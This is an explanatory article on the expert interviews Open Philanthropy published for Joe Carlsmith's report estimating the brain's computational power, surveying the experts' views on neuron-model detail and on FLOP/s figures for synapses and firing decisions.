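# Open Philanthropy's expert conversation notes for Joe Carlsmith's report on the brain's computational power

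## What are the conversation notes, and who was consulted?

In 2019 and 2020 Joe Carlsmith, a research analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), interviewed neuroscientists, physicists and computer scientists about how much computing power would be enough to do what the human brain does. The conversation notes are summaries of many of these interviews, which Open Philanthropy wrote and published with the experts' approval. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020) draws heavily on them, mostly in its endnotes. Carlsmith's training is in philosophy, and he tells readers that he is not an expert in neuroscience, computer science or physics, so much of the report depends on what others told him.

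### Why Open Philanthropy wanted a figure

Open Philanthropy funds work on the risks of advanced AI, and its funding decisions depend partly on when it thinks such AI might arrive. Earlier forecasters Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil projected when computer hardware would match the brain. The basic objection to this approach is that hardware is useless without the right software, which might be very hard to write. Machine learning changes that objection, because training uses computing power and data to produce software that nobody would know how to write by hand. Training also involves running a system many times, so the computing power needed to train it depends on how much is needed to run it. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that needs about 10¹⁰ arithmetic operations to classify one picture and took about 10¹⁹, a billion times as many, to train.

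An estimate of the brain's computational power can therefore help estimate what it would cost to train a system with human abilities. Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra was working on such an estimate. She drew on his analysis to investigate when it will be feasible to train different types of AI systems (Carlsmith 2020, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*). *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra 2020), a draft from July 2020, sets out her forecast for transformative AI (TAI).

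Carlsmith's and Cotra's reports both grew out of arguments by Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and now the head of the AI company Anthropic. Cotra also credits Paul Christiano, another adviser. Amodei suggested the simple model of a synapse that Carlsmith's main estimate starts from, and the names of two of Carlsmith's four methods. Carlsmith and Cotra each warn that their conclusions are their own, but because the reports share a starting point, they are not independent evidence for each other.

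Carlsmith does not forecast when AI will match the brain. He writes that even if his best guesses are right, it does not follow that such AI is coming soon, since someone still has to create it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, criticized the wider practice of using biology to predict when advanced AI will arrive in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that the brain's consumption is a poor guide to how much an AI will need or when it will be built. He compared the practice to predicting AI's arrival from the year engineers could first supply a computer with 20 watts, roughly the power a brain uses. This objection applies much more to Cotra's forecast than to Carlsmith's narrower question. Carlsmith grants that the first human-level systems could use far more or far less hardware than the brain's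 "equivalent".

### Neurons, spikes and FLOP/s

The human brain contains roughly 100 billion neurons, cells that specialize in sending and receiving signals. Their best-known signal is the spike, a brief electrical pulse. Each neuron keeps a voltage across its outer membrane, which contains ion channels, proteins that let ions (charged particles) through when they open. If the voltage reaches a threshold, a set of these channels opens, ions flow in, and the voltage jumps. This spike travels down the axon, a long fiber that branches at its end, to the synapses, where the neuron connects with others. There it can trigger the release of chemicals that cross a narrow gap and open channels on the receiving cell, which pushes that cell's voltage up or down.

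Most of these inputs arrive on the dendrites, the branches that spread out from the body of the receiving neuron. Together, the inputs determine whether and when the neuron spikes, a process called its firing decision. Modelers often summarize the expected effect of one synapse as a single number, the synaptic weight. Experience changes these weights, which is one way a brain learns.

Carlsmith measures computation in FLOPs, or floating point operations. One FLOP is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that a computer stores in a format like scientific notation, and FLOP/s is the number of these per second. Most of the experts' estimates are of the FLOPs needed per "spike through synapse", Carlsmith's term for one spike arriving at one synapse. Using this measure doesn't require the brain to perform anything like a FLOP. The measure leaves out memory and the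 speed at which a computer moves data, and Carlsmith assumes that both are adequate.

He tries four methods:

- The mechanistic method, which gets most of his attention and weight, estimates the FLOP/s needed to model the brain's signaling in enough detail to reproduce what the brain can do.
- The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job artificial systems can approximate, such as the retina, and scales up to the whole.
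- The limit method caps the figure from above, using the brain's energy supply and Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy cost for erasing information.
- The communication method, which he covers only briefly, infers computing power from how much information the brain moves between its parts.

### What the report concluded

Carlsmith finds it plausible that between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance on tasks. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is required. In 2020, a V100 graphics processor cost about $10,000 and could do up to about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, while the Fugaku supercomputer cost about $1 billion and did around 4 × 10¹⁷. The probabilities are Carlsmith's personal degrees of confidence. "More likely than not" means, roughly, that if he could win $10,000 by betting either for or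 against 10¹⁵ being enough, he would bet for it.

A given number of FLOP/s is "enough" if a computer with that capacity, running the right software, could do any task that a brain can do. The tasks Carlsmith has in mind are relationships between inputs and outputs, such as reading a description of a complex software problem and producing working code within an hour, or reviewing a paper submitted to *Nature* within a week. He picked these two examples because AI systems could not yet do them. The definition does not cover consciousness or moral status.

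Knowing how much computation is enough is different from knowing the minimum. Carlsmith compares the problem to building a bridge when the only bridge you know is an old one. You can count its bricks and learn that 100,000 are enough, but not how few you could use, because you have studied one example and have no theory of efficient bridges. Christiano thought the gap might be smaller than this suggests. According to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020*, he expects that across a wide enough range of tasks, the brain will do at least one nearly optimally while using much of its capacity. He compares this to a 1960s computer, which probably ran some algorithms, such as sorting, that were close to the best possible. If he is right, facts about the brain would also be evidence about the minimum. Carlsmith reports the argument without investigating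 it.

Nor is a sufficient budget the brain's "equivalent" in FLOP/s. If the old bridge is made of steel, asking how many bricks it is equivalent to has no clear answer until you say what you want to know. You might mean the fewest FLOP/s that could do the same tasks by any route, or by a route that resembles the brain's, or by one that engineers could realistically find, and these can be very different numbers. In an appendix Carlsmith does give probabilities for one particular kind of model, with a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse, each playing roughly the part it plays in the brain:

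| FLOP/s needed for that model | Carlsmith's probability |
| --- | --- |
| Below 10¹³ | about 15% |
| 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ | about 30% |
| 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ | about 30% |
| 10¹⁷ to 10²¹ | about 20% |
| Above 10²¹ | about 5% |

His median for it is around 10¹⁵, though he also thinks it very plausible that modeling every single neuron and synapse is overkill.

### How Open Philanthropy made the notes

Each document names the participants (the expert and Carlsmith), states that Open Philanthropy compiled the text, and sets out the expert's main points under topic headings. The notes are written in the third person, with phrases like "Dr. Marblestone thinks". Carlsmith describes them as non-verbatim and public with the experts' approval, and he thanks four people for help with them. The notes give the experts' views in Open Philanthropy's words, so it would be a mistake to read much into a particular word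 choice.

Some of the documents cover more than one interview. Open Philanthropy's nine-page *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone, 2019-2020* combines conversations with electronic messages and includes a few earlier points from Marblestone, a neuroscientist then at Google DeepMind. The Christiano notes and Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Stephen Larson, 2019-2020* also mix conversation and correspondence. Marblestone and Larson had read a draft of the report, so their notes may include reactions to Carlsmith's argument as well as opinions they held before reading it.

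Even in conversation, Carlsmith sometimes proposed ideas himself and asked the expert to respond. In the Marblestone notes, he suggests dividing the brain's signaling into ordinary neuron signaling, learning, alternative mechanisms and unknowns, and Marblestone finds this reasonable and close to his own division. Later, Carlsmith asks his opinion of an argument that the tree shape of dendrites limits how much computation they can add. Marblestone says the argument is consistent with his perspective and that he would like to see someone formalize it. This kind of agreement is some evidence for the argument, but weaker evidence than if Marblestone had raised it unprompted.

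Carlsmith also acknowledges giving weight to the experts' intuitions and speculations, and to factual statements he did not independently verify. The notes let readers see which claims these are and who made them, which is more useful than the usual "personal communication" footnote but doesn't make the claims more reliable.

### The experts

Carlsmith thanks 33 outside experts for talking with him, 25 in neuroscience and eight in other fields. He separately thanks Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, Amodei, Christiano and Marblestone. Open Philanthropy published notes from conversations with at least 21 people: 19 of the 33 outside experts, plus Christiano and Marblestone. Amodei's contributions appear only as credits in Carlsmith's endnotes.

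The table below covers 18 of the 21 in roughly chronological order. The dates come from the notes or from their entries on Open Philanthropy's website, including the index in *Research & Updates*.

| Expert | Field and post at the time | Date given | Main subject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rosa Cao | Philosophy, Stanford | Aug 7, 2019 | Computational models of biophysical processes |
| Shaul Druckmann | Neurobiology, Stanford | Sept 5, 2019 | Computing power needed to model brain processes |
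| Konrad Kording | Neuroscience, University of Pennsylvania | Sept 11, 2019 | Ways of making brain-based estimates |
| Anthony Zador | Neuroscience, Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory | Sept 12, 2019 | Computational role of different brain processes |
| Erik De Schutter | Computational neuroscience, Okinawa Institute | Sept 17, 2019 | Complexity of brain processes |
| Eric Jonas | Computer science, University of Chicago | Sept 17, 2019 | State of neuroscientific knowledge |
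| Dong Song | Biomedical engineering, University of Southern California | Sept 19, 2019 | Neurons as the unit of computation |
| Blake Richards | Neuroscience and computer science, McGill | Sept 20, 2019 | Modeling learning |
| Barak Pearlmutter | Computer science, Maynooth | Sept 23, 2019 | Computing power needed to model brain processes |
| Markus Meister | Biology, Caltech | Sept 24, 2019 | Evidence from the retina |
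| Chris Eliasmith | Philosophy and engineering, Waterloo | Sept 25, 2019 | Large-scale brain simulations |
| E.J. Chichilnisky | Neurosurgery and ophthalmology, Stanford | Jan 23, 2020 | Replicating the retina |
| Jared Kaplan | Physics, Johns Hopkins | Jan 23, 2020 | Landauer's principle |
| Jess Riedel | Physics, NTT Research | Mar 1, 2020 | Landauer's principle |
| Paul Christiano | AI research, OpenAI | Fall 2019 to spring 2020 | Communication in the brain; Landauer's principle |
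| Stephen Larson | MetaCell and OpenWorm | 2019–2020 | Computing power needed for biophysical processes |
| Adam Marblestone | Neuroscience and AI, Google DeepMind | 2019–2020 | Factors in estimating the brain's FLOP/s |
| Eve Marder | Neuroscience, Brandeis | May/June 2020 | A small neural circuit in crustaceans |

The other three are Stephen Baccus, a neuroscientist; Michael Frank, whom Carlsmith lists under other fields; and David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute, who discussed Landauer's principle.

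Larson, Marblestone, Riedel, Nick Hardy, Grace Lindsay and David Wallace also commented on early drafts or parts of them, and Riedel gave detailed help with the section on the limit method. Six other neuroscientists, whom Carlsmith doesn't name, read a later draft. Their comments may have caught mistakes, but nobody outside the project can tell what they objected to or how much their comments changed the text.

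### How representative they were

Carlsmith made no rigorous attempt to get a representative sample of experts. In an endnote, he lists the factors that influenced whom he consulted: expertise on a relevant issue, willingness to talk with him about the subject, recommendation by an expert he had already spoken with, and connection, sometimes a few steps removed, to the professional and social circles around Open Philanthropy. He thinks these factors plausibly correlate with sympathy for lower FLOP/s requirements.

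He doesn't explain why, but it isn't hard to guess. According to the Open Philanthropy notes, Marblestone thinks it very unlikely that a large number of neuroscientists would ever agree on a FLOP/s figure. He adds that one possible view is that nobody can say anything until science understands the brain's molecular processes in great detail. A neuroscientist who holds that view has little reason to help Open Philanthropy estimate a number. Referrals could skew the group further if people who like simple models tend to recommend others who do.

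Some of the 33 had also published on the question before. Eric Drexler, for example, argued in 2019 that a machine with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s likely equals or exceeds the brain's raw capacity. He may still be right, but a similar number from him supports Carlsmith's estimate less than one from someone picked at random would.

This matters for the headline figure because Carlsmith finds 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible partly on the strength of the direct arguments and partly because "various experts" were sympathetic to it. Counting the experts' views would be almost useless as a poll of neuroscientists, but their reasons are worth more, since a reader can judge an argument about synapses without knowing how the person who made it was invited. The experts were also not all on one side. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, Larson would default to the most conservative, worst-case estimates and put the burden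 of proof on anyone who wants to simplify the biology.

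## How much biological detail did the experts think a model neuron needs?

Several experts expected fairly simple model neurons to be enough to match what the brain does. Others thought neuroscientists had no way of knowing yet, and hardly anyone claimed to have proof. The answer matters for Carlsmith's estimate because the most detailed model neurons take billions of times more computation to run than the simplest.

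### From integrate-and-fire to molecular reactions

An integrate-and-fire model represents a neuron's voltage with a single number. Incoming spikes raise or lower it, and when it reaches a threshold, the model spikes and resets. This takes about 5 to 13 FLOPs per simulated millisecond. Neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich's model takes 13 FLOPs, but it has a second equation and can reproduce more kinds of behavior, such as firing that slows down while an input continues. The Hodgkin-Huxley model has equations for the ion channels in the membrane. It needs about 1,200 FLOPs per millisecond, partly because it advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond.

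All of these treat the neuron as one compartment with the same voltage everywhere. Multi-compartment models divide the dendrites into pieces, each with its own voltage. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Erik De Schutter, September 17, 2019*, older multi-compartment models used pieces tens of microns long, which are small enough for modeling voltage but too large for modeling molecular events. Researchers can now model molecular reactions using three-dimensional meshes with a resolution of about 100 nanometers.

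Carlsmith scales several models up to 100 billion neurons. The one that needs the least computation, a ReLU, comes from artificial neural networks. It adds up its weighted inputs and replaces a negative total with zero.

| Model of the firing decision | Time step | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | 10 ms | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich model | 1 ms | 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, one compartment | 0.1 ms | 10¹⁷ |
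| Seven-layer network that imitates a detailed model neuron | 1 ms | 10²¹ |
| The detailed model neuron itself | unclear | perhaps 10²⁴ |

He took the Izhikevich and Hodgkin-Huxley costs from a 2004 paper by Izhikevich without verifying them, and he calls the last row especially rough.

The brain has at least a thousand times more synapses than neurons, and in Chris Eliasmith's simulations, synaptic input takes three or four orders of magnitude more computation than firing decisions. Firing decisions make up a larger share of Carlsmith's estimate because he counts computation for a synapse only when a spike arrives, about once a second or less, but counts it for a neuron at every time step, often a thousand times a second or more. Christiano suggested that a modeler could reduce the computation by collecting a neuron's inputs over many steps and then working out its spikes all at once.

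### Experts who named a level

Dong Song builds prostheses for the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, using a model trained on recordings of neurons' inputs and outputs. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Dong Song, September 19, 2019*, he thinks that a spiking model with a rich range of behavior is enough to replicate human-level intelligence, if the wiring is also right. He reasons that what happens inside a neuron affects other neurons only through the timing of its spikes, so a model that produces the same spikes from the same inputs can replace it. He also thinks the Hodgkin-Huxley equations are redundant, since many combinations of ion channels produce the same behavior.

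But Song thinks the simplest spiking models probably aren't enough, including linear integrate-and-fire neurons, the Izhikevich model and the model in his own prostheses. He grants that this would be hard to prove. In his argument about spikes, he explains what a model has to copy, but the copying could still take a lot of computation, because the path from inputs to spikes could be complicated.

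Eliasmith starts with simple models and adds detail only when they fail. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Chris Eliasmith, September 25, 2019* describes SPAUN, his simulation of 6.5 million neurons, which performs perception, pattern recognition and motor tasks. It also matches some measurements of real brains, such as firing statistics. Eliasmith thinks this success would be substantially less likely if the brain did these tasks through mechanisms his models leave out. He expects neurons roughly as detailed as SPAUN's, possibly with some extra processing in the dendrites, to be enough to model a whole brain.

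This is evidence, but SPAUN has fewer than one neuron for every 10,000 in a human brain, and its tasks may be so easy that bad neuron models can do them as well as good ones. Shaul Druckmann has a similar worry about the tasks that neuroscientists give to animals. A few highly simplified neurons can choose between two responses, and so can models that look nothing like neurons. Eliasmith accepts that nobody is close to being able to test what a whole human brain requires.

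E.J. Chichilnisky places the best models somewhere in the middle. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor E.J. Chichilnisky, January 23, 2020*, he expects each cell to do something more complicated than a weighted sum followed by a simple nonlinear step, but he doesn't think a model has to include every ion channel. He does see an advantage in studying the biophysics closely, because it might reveal a compact description of a neuron that nobody would find by adding terms to a simple model. Similarly, you can approximate a cosine with a very long polynomial, but it is much simpler to use a cosine if you know that's what you are looking at.

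Konrad Kording thought a model neuron needs considerably more detail. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Konrad Kording, September 11, 2019*, his hunch is that replicating firing decisions would require dividing a neuron into pieces of about ten microns, or hundreds, maybe thousands, of compartments per neuron. Within a small enough piece, molecules even out so quickly that a single average can represent them, which isn't true across a whole neuron.

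Kording expects the differences between pieces to matter because of how he thinks the brain learns. To adjust a synapse usefully, the brain must work out how it contributed to the neuron's firing. He argues that the brain could use the same signal to adjust ion channels without extra work, so it probably tunes both. There are many more ion channels than synapses, and they change how synapses interact. If he's right, the variation that Song considers redundant could store something the brain has learned. Kording adds that current techniques are very bad at measuring such changes in ion channels, so the evidence to settle this is mostly missing.

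### Experts who doubted that anyone could name one

De Schutter thinks neuroscience can't yet place any limit on how much biological detail might matter. He sees many common simplifications as customs of the field without a solid scientific basis. He also expects complexity because of how evolution works. If only one protein or cell performed some function, one bad mutation could make the whole system fail, so evolution favors parts with several overlapping functions. A researcher who finds one function for a part may therefore have missed others. His claim is about the brain, though, and he thinks people could probably build AI systems that have very little to do with how it works.

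Stephen Larson thinks integrate-and-fire neurons are unlikely to be enough. His caution comes partly from OpenWorm, a project he co-founded to simulate the nematode *C. elegans*. The worm has only 302 neurons, but according to Open Philanthropy's notes, no model captures even half of its nervous system's biological behavior. A very simple network can make a simulated worm crawl forward, but it needs retraining to make the worm crawl backward, and even then the simulated worm may not reverse for the same reasons a real one does. OpenWorm uses neurons at roughly the Hodgkin-Huxley level with some additions, and Larson hopes to get the behavior right first and simplify afterward.

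It's unclear how much the failure to simulate the worm shows about the detail a model neuron needs. Marblestone thinks the main obstacle may be finding the right parameters, and he sees no reason why swimming and following food should take huge amounts of computation. Larson himself partly blames limited measurements, since researchers are only now becoming able to record the worm's nervous system well enough. OpenWorm also wants its model's internal activity to match measurements of a real worm, which is a stricter test than Carlsmith's, which concerns only inputs and outputs.

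Eric Jonas questioned whether researchers know enough about single neurons to discuss the computing power of networks. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Eric Jonas, September 17, 2019*, many electrophysiologists think nobody knows what individual neurons are doing, and Jonas is sympathetic to this view. Even with a billion transistors, he wouldn't know how to build a reasonable simulation of a neuron. He thinks modeling dendritic activity could conceivably take one to five orders of magnitude more computation than a model that only sums its inputs, though he also thinks it's reasonable to expect simplified dendrites to work.

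Rosa Cao, a philosopher, thinks the question is incomplete. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Rosa Cao, August 7, 2019*, there is no privileged description of the computations that the brain performs. You have to choose which input-output relationship you care about, and how much error you will accept, before you can ask which details matter. Eliasmith, who is much more optimistic about simple models, agrees that no model or level of detail is privileged. Cao also points out that protein interactions just happen in the brain, but simulating them takes a lot of computation. She thinks that a model containing only the dynamics that matter for some set of tasks might need little computation. However, nobody has a principled way to identify those dynamics.

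### Unknown or required?

In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Shaul Druckmann, September 5, 2019*, Druckmann tends to side with those who think that if some biological complication were important, neuroscientists would not currently be able to tell. But he would be extremely surprised if future working models of human intelligence included large amounts of biophysical detail. He expects them to consist of very many simple artificial neurons, without the ion-channel equations of Hodgkin and Huxley.

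He reasons that the brain had to meet constraints that engineers don't face. Genes had to be able to specify it, and it had to fit through the birth canal. Engineers can probably get the same nonlinear behavior more efficiently another way. He sees no evidence that copying the biology is strictly necessary, and is unsure what such evidence would look like, since a big enough neural network can imitate almost any input-output relationship.

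But if matching one neuron took thousands of artificial ones, a brain model could leave out all the biological detail and still need enormous computing power.

Chichilnisky doesn't know anyone in the field who thinks detailed biophysical modeling is strictly required. Song guesses that most neuroscientists, if they had to vote, would pick the spiking neuron as the level that explains most of brain function. Druckmann thinks the field has largely given up on detailed models because researchers lack the data to set their many parameters, not because it has shown the models to be unnecessary. If he is right, the popularity of simple models is weak evidence that they are good enough.

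### The crab's stomach

The stomatogastric ganglion is a circuit of about 30 neurons in the stomachs of crabs and related crustaceans. It produces rhythms that control muscles. It is one of the few neural circuits where researchers know what the circuit is supposed to do and can measure whether it is working.

According to Open Philanthropy's notes, Marblestone sees the crab circuit as evidence that neuron models can be simplified, because Hodgkin-Huxley-type models reproduce its rhythms very well. Gene expression levels in equivalent neurons vary a lot between crabs but are correlated within each crab. He reads this as a sign that many different settings produce the same working circuit, and that the molecular machinery exists to find one of them. He suggests the whole brain may work this way. Chichilnisky also cites the circuit as a case where only the high-level computation matters.

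Eve Marder, whose lab did much of this work, is more cautious. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Eve Marder, May/June 2020*, she confirms that she and her collaborators have replicated the rhythms with single-compartment models, but she is concerned about what happens when the circuit changes from one state to another. Real circuits do this smoothly, as when an animal speeds up from a slow walk. A model that includes only three of a neuron's eight kinds of ion channel can jump abruptly into different behavior partway through the change. One hypothesis is that neurons have so many overlapping channels to prevent this.

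Marblestone and Marder mostly agree on the facts. He says that the fast computation is understandable within any one state, and she says that simple models break down between states. Her objection seems to count more against the models that need the least compute than against Carlsmith's Hodgkin-Huxley figure, since adding a few more channels to a single compartment shouldn't multiply the compute required by thousands. Her broader point, which is harder to answer, is that you can't tell whether a simplification has lost something essential unless you know what the circuit has to do, and for most of the brain nobody knows.

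### Predicting spikes from injected current

In neuron-modeling contests, experimenters inject a fluctuating current into the cell body of a real neuron, record its spikes, and see which model predicts them best. Eliasmith notes that simple models seem to have beaten complex ones, because they have fewer parameters and are less likely to fit noise. Exponential integrate-and-fire models, in which the voltage rises steeply near the threshold, have done unusually well. A 2012 review that Carlsmith cites found that models of this general kind predicted between 60% and 82% of the predictable spikes in pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex.

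De Schutter accepts that these fits are very accurate, and more accurate than current biophysical models could achieve. But he notes that most input in a living brain arrives at the dendrites, so injecting current into the cell body bypasses any processing they would do. Druckmann adds that the organizers of one contest designed the current by assuming that inputs arrive at random and that dendrites simply add them up. Fairly simple models are adequate if those assumptions are true, but the contest can't test the assumptions. He also thinks the scoring was fairly easy to game.

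The contests therefore support Eliasmith only on the last step, from current in the cell body to a spike.

### Do dendrites add much computation?

Dendrites can produce their own local spikes, and two inputs that arrive together on one branch can have a different effect from the sum of their separate effects. Amodei suggested that modeling this might not add much computation. If each part of a dendrite adds up its inputs and applies one nonlinear step before passing on the result, there can't be more of these steps than there are inputs, because dendrites branch like a tree.

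Carlsmith works through an example with 1,000 inputs, counting 1 FLOP per addition and 10 per nonlinear step. A neuron without dendrites needs 1,010 FLOPs. Dividing the inputs among ten dendritic subunits raises the total only to 1,120, and even one subunit for every input would raise it to only roughly 11 times the figure without dendrites. Marblestone finds the argument very interesting because it rules out the compute-heavy case in which every synapse can interact with every other. Eliasmith is also sympathetic and guesses that nonlinear dendrites might double the number of FLOPs.

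Carlsmith points out, however, that the example counts computation for every input at every time step, while his estimate counts it only for inputs that receive a spike. If a model has to recompute the nonlinear steps every millisecond, whether or not a spike arrives, then 100 or 1,000 of them per neuron could multiply his estimate by about the same factor. Druckmann has a more basic objection, that the small networks people use to represent dendrites are just guesses about how neurons respond to realistic input.

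In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) fed random synaptic inputs to a detailed computer model of a pyramidal neuron and trained artificial networks to predict its voltage and spikes to the millisecond. This took a network with seven layers of 128 channels each. The neuron model included NMDA receptors, which open depending on local voltage and stay open for a relatively long time. When they removed the currents from these receptors, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units was enough. Carlsmith estimates that the seven-layer network would take about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per neuron, or 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for the brain.

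He doesn't treat this as strong evidence. The work was new and unpublished, the network had to match voltage as well as spikes, and the three researchers thought a smaller one might exist. Marblestone also wanted to know how hard they had looked for one. Druckmann worried that imitating a real neuron might take more layers. Real inputs sometimes cluster on one part of a dendrite, which triggers stronger nonlinear effects, so random inputs may make a neuron look easier to imitate than it is. Adding other features of real neurons might also require more layers. Druckmann thought ten layers would be manageable and 500 would be a pain, but nobody knows how many are needed.

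### What the report concluded about firing decisions

Carlsmith's best guess is that running a single-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley model of every neuron is overkill. He therefore uses the 10¹⁷ FLOP/s this would require as his high-end figure for firing decisions. His low-end figure is 10¹³, and he treats the Izhikevich model's 10¹⁵ as a reasonable default.

In his endnotes, Carlsmith cites Anthony Zador, who thought that integrate-and-fire models, or something like them, would be adequate, and Stephen Baccus, who recalled an estimate that about five dendritic subunits would be enough. He also cites Song on the redundancy of the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, Marder on the success and limits of the crab models, Druckmann against the tree argument, and Larson against treating neurons as very simple. His default is still a model that Song thinks is probably not sufficient.

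Carlsmith's impression is that a substantial fraction, maybe a majority, of computational neuroscientists with a definite opinion would agree with him about Hodgkin-Huxley. He acknowledges that very few of the comments behind this impression are publicly documented. He considers dendrites probably the largest source of uncertainty about firing decisions. The seven-layer result is the main evidence he found that dendrites could dramatically change his conclusions about those decisions.

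### Smaller networks since 2020

The seven-layer study can no longer be discounted as unpublished, since the journal *Neuron* published it in 2021. According to ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, a summary from the researchers' own institute at the Hebrew University, imitating one cortical neuron took around 600 to 900 simple artificial ones. How much of this capacity the brain uses is a question for future work, according to the summary.

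Carlsmith was right to suspect that a smaller network would work. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) predicted the same detailed model's spikes to the same standard with about 50,000 trainable parameters, compared with about 10 million in the seven-layer network. Their model stores a set of memory values that fade at different rates. At each step, a small network uses these values and the new inputs to update the memory. The seven-layer network has no such memory, so its input is a window of past inputs.

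In a second version, Spieler and colleagues first added up neighboring inputs, as if they lay on the same stretch of dendrite, which cut the total to about 8,000 parameters. Simple addition within a branch lost almost nothing, which fits the idea behind the tree argument, but it works only if the model includes information about which inputs are neighbors. The model also needed 10 to 20 memory values, far more than typical simplified neurons have, and it did much worse without its nonlinear layer.

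Even with these reductions, the computation needed stays above Carlsmith's range. He estimates that the seven-layer network uses about two FLOPs per parameter per millisecond. At that rate, modeling 100 billion neurons would take about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s with 50,000 parameters per neuron, or about 2 × 10¹⁸ with 8,000. The smaller figure is roughly a thousand times below the original estimate but still more than ten times his high end for firing decisions. It could fall further if the brain's tasks don't require predicting every spike to the millisecond.

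Human neurons may also be harder to imitate. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (Shapira, Aizenbud et al., 2025) reviews work that compared detailed models of human and rat neurons from layers 2 and 3 of the cortex. Networks of every depth tested imitated the human models less accurately than the rat models. The human dendrites could also produce about 25 separate local spikes at once, compared with 14 in the rat. The 8,000-parameter result is for one model of a layer 5 neuron, so 8,000 may be too few for these cells. All of these networks also imitate computer models of neurons, and Druckmann already suspected that such models leave out things that matter. His worst example was calcium, which moves around a real cell and affects its ion channels in ways that most of the models greatly simplify.

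## What FLOP/s figures did the experts' answers imply?

Besides firing decisions, Carlsmith's mechanistic estimate covers activity at synapses, learning, and the less familiar ways that cells signal to each other. Few experts gave numbers for any of this. The figures from those who did mostly work out to roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the whole brain, though Konrad Kording also gave a high estimate of 10²⁰.

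### The formula

Carlsmith adds up three costs:

Total FLOP/s = standard neuron signaling + learning + other signaling mechanisms

Standard neuron signaling consists of firing decisions and synaptic transmission, which is the effect of an arriving spike on the receiving neuron. Learning covers the changes that experience makes to synapses and neurons. The last term covers everything else, such as signals from cells that aren't neurons and chemicals that spread through the space between cells.

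Like Marblestone, Druckmann and Pearlmutter found this breakdown reasonable when Carlsmith suggested it to them with a fourth category for unknowns. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Prof. Barak Pearlmutter, September 23, 2019*, Pearlmutter added that the resulting figure might be too high, because computers can use tricks the brain can't and some of what the brain does may be maintenance that a computer doesn't need.

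Carlsmith's final formula has no separate term for unknowns. He groups them with the other signaling mechanisms, which he guesses add little to the total. Anthony Zador's view supports this. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Anthony Zador, September 12, 2019*, he doubts that biologists have missed any major component of the brain, given how much work has gone into studying nervous systems. He thinks the huge unknowns are in how circuits are organized.

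### From synapses to FLOP/s

A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, or 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses in all. Carlsmith assumes that each synapse receives an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second. That makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes through synapses per second. If each of these takes 1 to 100 FLOPs, synaptic transmission requires 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

Carlsmith assumes a lower firing rate than most. The experts tended to use 1 to 10 spikes per second, and many older estimates use around 100. He does so mainly because spikes use energy. He cites a 2003 calculation by Peter Lennie, who put the average in the cortex at 0.16 spikes per second and found that 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Recordings may also exaggerate the rate, since they tend to miss neurons that rarely fire. If the true average is 10 spikes per second, the top of the range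 rises tenfold.

One FLOP per spike is enough if the spike's only relevant effect is to raise or lower the receiving neuron's voltage by the synaptic weight. A spike either arrives or doesn't, so the model only has to add the weight to the voltage, without multiplying anything. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, Druckmann says most people assume that a single weight is enough, if you set learning aside.

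The upper figure of 100 comes partly from Rahul Sarpeshkar's 2010 book *Ultra Low Power Bioelectronics*, which allots 40 FLOPs to the way a spike's effect changes over about 20 milliseconds. In Open Philanthropy's notes, Marblestone agreed that this timing matters, because incoming spikes have to coincide and add up properly, but expected that a modeler could simplify the calculation or leave it out. The rest of the 100 is a margin that would cover, for example, the randomness of real synapses, which release their chemicals only some of the times a spike arrives. Christiano thought imitating this randomness would take little compute. De Schutter considered it an open question whether the brain manipulates the randomness in more complicated ways.

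All of this assumes that a synapse needs no computation between spikes. If a model had to update every synapse every millisecond, even one FLOP per update would require 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Carlsmith lists this possibility first among the ways the range could be too low.

Carlsmith says he didn't analyze synaptic transmission, firing decisions and learning independently, so his nearly identical ranges for them don't confirm each other. He started from one FLOP per spike through a synapse and noticed that allowing 10 to 100 times as much would cover much of the rest. Adding the three ranges would strictly give 3 × 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷, but he considers that misleadingly precise.

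### The numbers the experts gave

Marblestone was fairly comfortable with a low estimate of 1 FLOP per spike through a synapse and a high estimate of about 100, and his best guess was 10 to 100. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, he thought one FLOP might be too few because a synapse's effect on the receiving cell could depend on several things, including the synapse's own recent spikes and the concentrations of different ions. He imagined something like a small machine with dozens of possible states. But he thought thousands of FLOPs per spike would be "very strange", because a synapse has a limited number of mechanisms and each is noisy.

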